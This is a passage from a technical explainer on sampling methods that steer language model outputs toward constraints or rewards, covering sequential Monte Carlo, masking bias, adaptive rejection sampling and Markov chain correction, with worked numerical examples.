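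Llama took 0.33 seconds to write one JSON answer with a single prompt, 1.93 seconds with token-by-token combination, and 4.62 seconds with ten candidates. Combining models that split text into different tokens took 76 to 155 seconds per answer, because the program had to work byte by byte.

### Sentences with a given structure

Xefteri and colleagues asked models to write sentences that matched a given syntax tree, which specifies the part of speech of every word and how the words form phrases. Their forecast came from a network that estimates how well the words so far fit the tree. They measured success by F1, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap between the requested phrases and those in the generated sentence.

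With 20 candidates from the base model, sequential Monte Carlo raised F1 from 12 to 28 for GPT-2 Large and from 29 to 58 for an instruction-tuned Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. Resampling midway usually scored higher than weighting the same number of finished sentences, but it scored slightly lower when the prompt included five examples.

Changing the proposal had a larger effect. The team multiplied the base model's probabilities by those of a simple model that predicts each word from its required part of speech and that of the next word. F1 then reached about 93 with only six candidates. But the simple model also restricted the vocabulary, which made the sentences more repetitive, especially for GPT-2 Large.

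### Searching over whole responses

Another way to improve the proposal is to learn from finished texts and start again. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) works on pre-logits, the vectors from which a model computes its token scores. The program generates a set of complete responses by adding random noise to the vector at every position and taking the highest-scoring token each time. It scores each response and averages the noise, giving more weight to noise that led to high rewards. The next round's noise is centred on this average. After the last round, the program returns the response with the highest reward from any round.

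If $u_t$ is the current centre at position $t$, $v_t$ the noise actually added, and $\sigma^2$ its variance, a response with reward $r$ has a weight proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{r}{\lambda} - \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_t u_t \cdot v_t\right)$$

The second term corrects for drawing noise around $u_t$ instead of zero, just as dividing by $q(x)$ does in ordinary importance sampling.

Kanai and colleagues considered fixing the first tokens before moving on to later ones, as is common in the control theory they build on, but rejected this because the responses would lose diversity. They report higher rewards than best-of-n for the same number of samples. As with best-of-n, part of that gain could be reward hacking. The rounds have to run one after another, so the method takes longer than best-of-n when there is enough parallel hardware. Because the method chooses tokens greedily and returns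 the response with the highest reward, its outputs don't follow the base model's combined distribution.

### How masking distorts a hard rule

For grammars and other hard rules, a program can often detect a violation before the text is complete. Masking uses this information but distorts the distribution, as in the earlier example with binary digits.

Suppose a form accepts only "New Delhi" and "Cape Town". The base model starts with "New" 80% of the time and "Cape" 20% of the time. It follows "New" with "York" 90% of the time, and "Cape" with "Town" 90% of the time.

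| Text | Base model | Exact target | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 72% | 0 | 0 |
| New Delhi | 8% | 31% | 80% |
| Cape Town | 18% | 69% | 20% |
| Cape Verde | 2% | 0 | 0 |

Masking allows "New", because "New Delhi" is still possible, and then forces "Delhi". "New Delhi" therefore receives all the probability of "New York" in addition to its own, although the base model assigns "Cape Town" more than twice the probability of "New Delhi".

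Weighting candidates by the product of the probabilities kept at each position can correct this, as it does for the top-k restriction. The weight is 0.1 for "New Delhi" and 0.9 for "Cape Town". Resampling enough masked candidates with these weights restores the exact proportions, and every candidate obeys the rule.

### An exact method that learns from rejections

Constrained adaptive rejection sampling (2025) gives exact samples without weights. It starts like ordinary rejection sampling, drawing texts from the base model and discarding those that break the rule. It also records each failure in a prefix tree and removes that failure's probability from later draws.

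In the example, the first draw is most likely "New York". After rejecting it, the program removes its 72% probability, which leaves 28% for the remaining texts. The next draw starts with "New" only 8/28, or 29%, of the time, and then always continues with "Delhi". The acceptance rate rises from 26% to 93%. Once the program has also rejected "Cape Verde", it accepts every draw.

Let $r$ be the share of a beginning's possible continuations, measured by base probability, that the program already knows to be invalid. The next-token rule is

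$$b(x_t \mid x_{<t})\, \frac{1 - r(x_{\le t})}{1 - r(x_{<t})}$$

This is the exact next-token formula with $1-r$ in place of $V$. For a hard rule, $V$ is the share of continuations that are valid, so $1-r$ starts at 1 and falls towards $V$ as the program finds more failures. The samples are exact from the start because the program removes only invalid texts, which leaves the valid ones in their original proportions.

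The method works best when the program can detect bad beginnings early and remove whole branches at once. It also helps to draw many samples for the same prompt, because a new prompt changes the base probabilities and requires a new tree. If a rule can only be checked at the end of a long text, each failure removes only a tiny amount of probability, and the method is hardly faster than ordinary rejection sampling.

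### The Markov chain alternative

A Markov chain can start from a masked text and correct the distribution of masked texts over repeated steps. At each step, the program writes another masked text, which already obeys the grammar, and uses the Metropolis–Hastings rule, as before, to decide whether to move to it. If the new text has a higher weight than the current one, the program always moves. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the new weight divided by the current weight.

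In the example, the chain always accepts a move from "New Delhi" to "Cape Town" but accepts the reverse move only one time in nine. The share of "New Delhi" falls from 80% to 66% after one step and to 32% after ten, close to the exact value of 31%. Each step requires generating one new text, and stopping early leaves the distribution somewhat distorted. Unlike constrained adaptive rejection sampling, the chain can always return a valid text.

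*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* gives a version for graded energies. At each position, the program draws several continuations from the base model and picks one with probability proportional to its forecast. It also records the average forecast at each position, and these averages give the exact weight needed to accept or reject the finished text.

When the forecast error is of order $1/T$, the number of chain steps in the paper's guarantee grows with $\ln(1/\delta)$, whereas the number of candidates in sequential Monte Carlo grows with $1/\delta$. Reducing the permitted error $\delta$ from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore triples the steps but multiplies the candidates by 100, so the chain's advantage is greatest when high accuracy is needed. However, the chain's total computation grows faster with length, as $T^3$ instead of $T^2$ ignoring logarithmic factors,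 partly because it needs more continuations at each position. The paper reports no experiments.

### Shared beginnings and the choice of method

Resampling unfinished texts reduces diversity because the surviving texts are often copies that diverged late. In the four-sentence example, about ten of the 100 final candidates meet the requirement throughout. These have only about four different first sentences, and two picked at random share a first sentence 27% of the time.

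Sharing does little harm if the user wants one text. A user who wants ten different stories should run the procedure ten times, which takes 1,000 candidates here, far fewer than the 100,000 finished texts needed on average to find ten independent successes. Within a single run, resampling only when the effective sample size is low preserves more variety, as do repairs like those of Markovic-Voronov and colleagues.

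When the wanted property is common, resampling finished texts is simpler and keeps the candidates independent. A few dozen candidates then nearly always include a success, so sequential Monte Carlo adds little. Resampling finished texts is also better when no reliable forecast exists, or when a model returns only complete answers and can't continue an unfinished text.

The choice between resampling whole texts and resampling unfinished ones can also depend on how much computation scoring takes. With 25 candidates of 1,000 tokens, whole-text resampling evaluates the energy 25 times. Scoring every candidate after each block of 64 tokens takes 400 evaluations, and each resampling step can't start until the slowest candidate has finished its block. If a large network computes the energy, the same computation might be enough to produce many more finished candidates.
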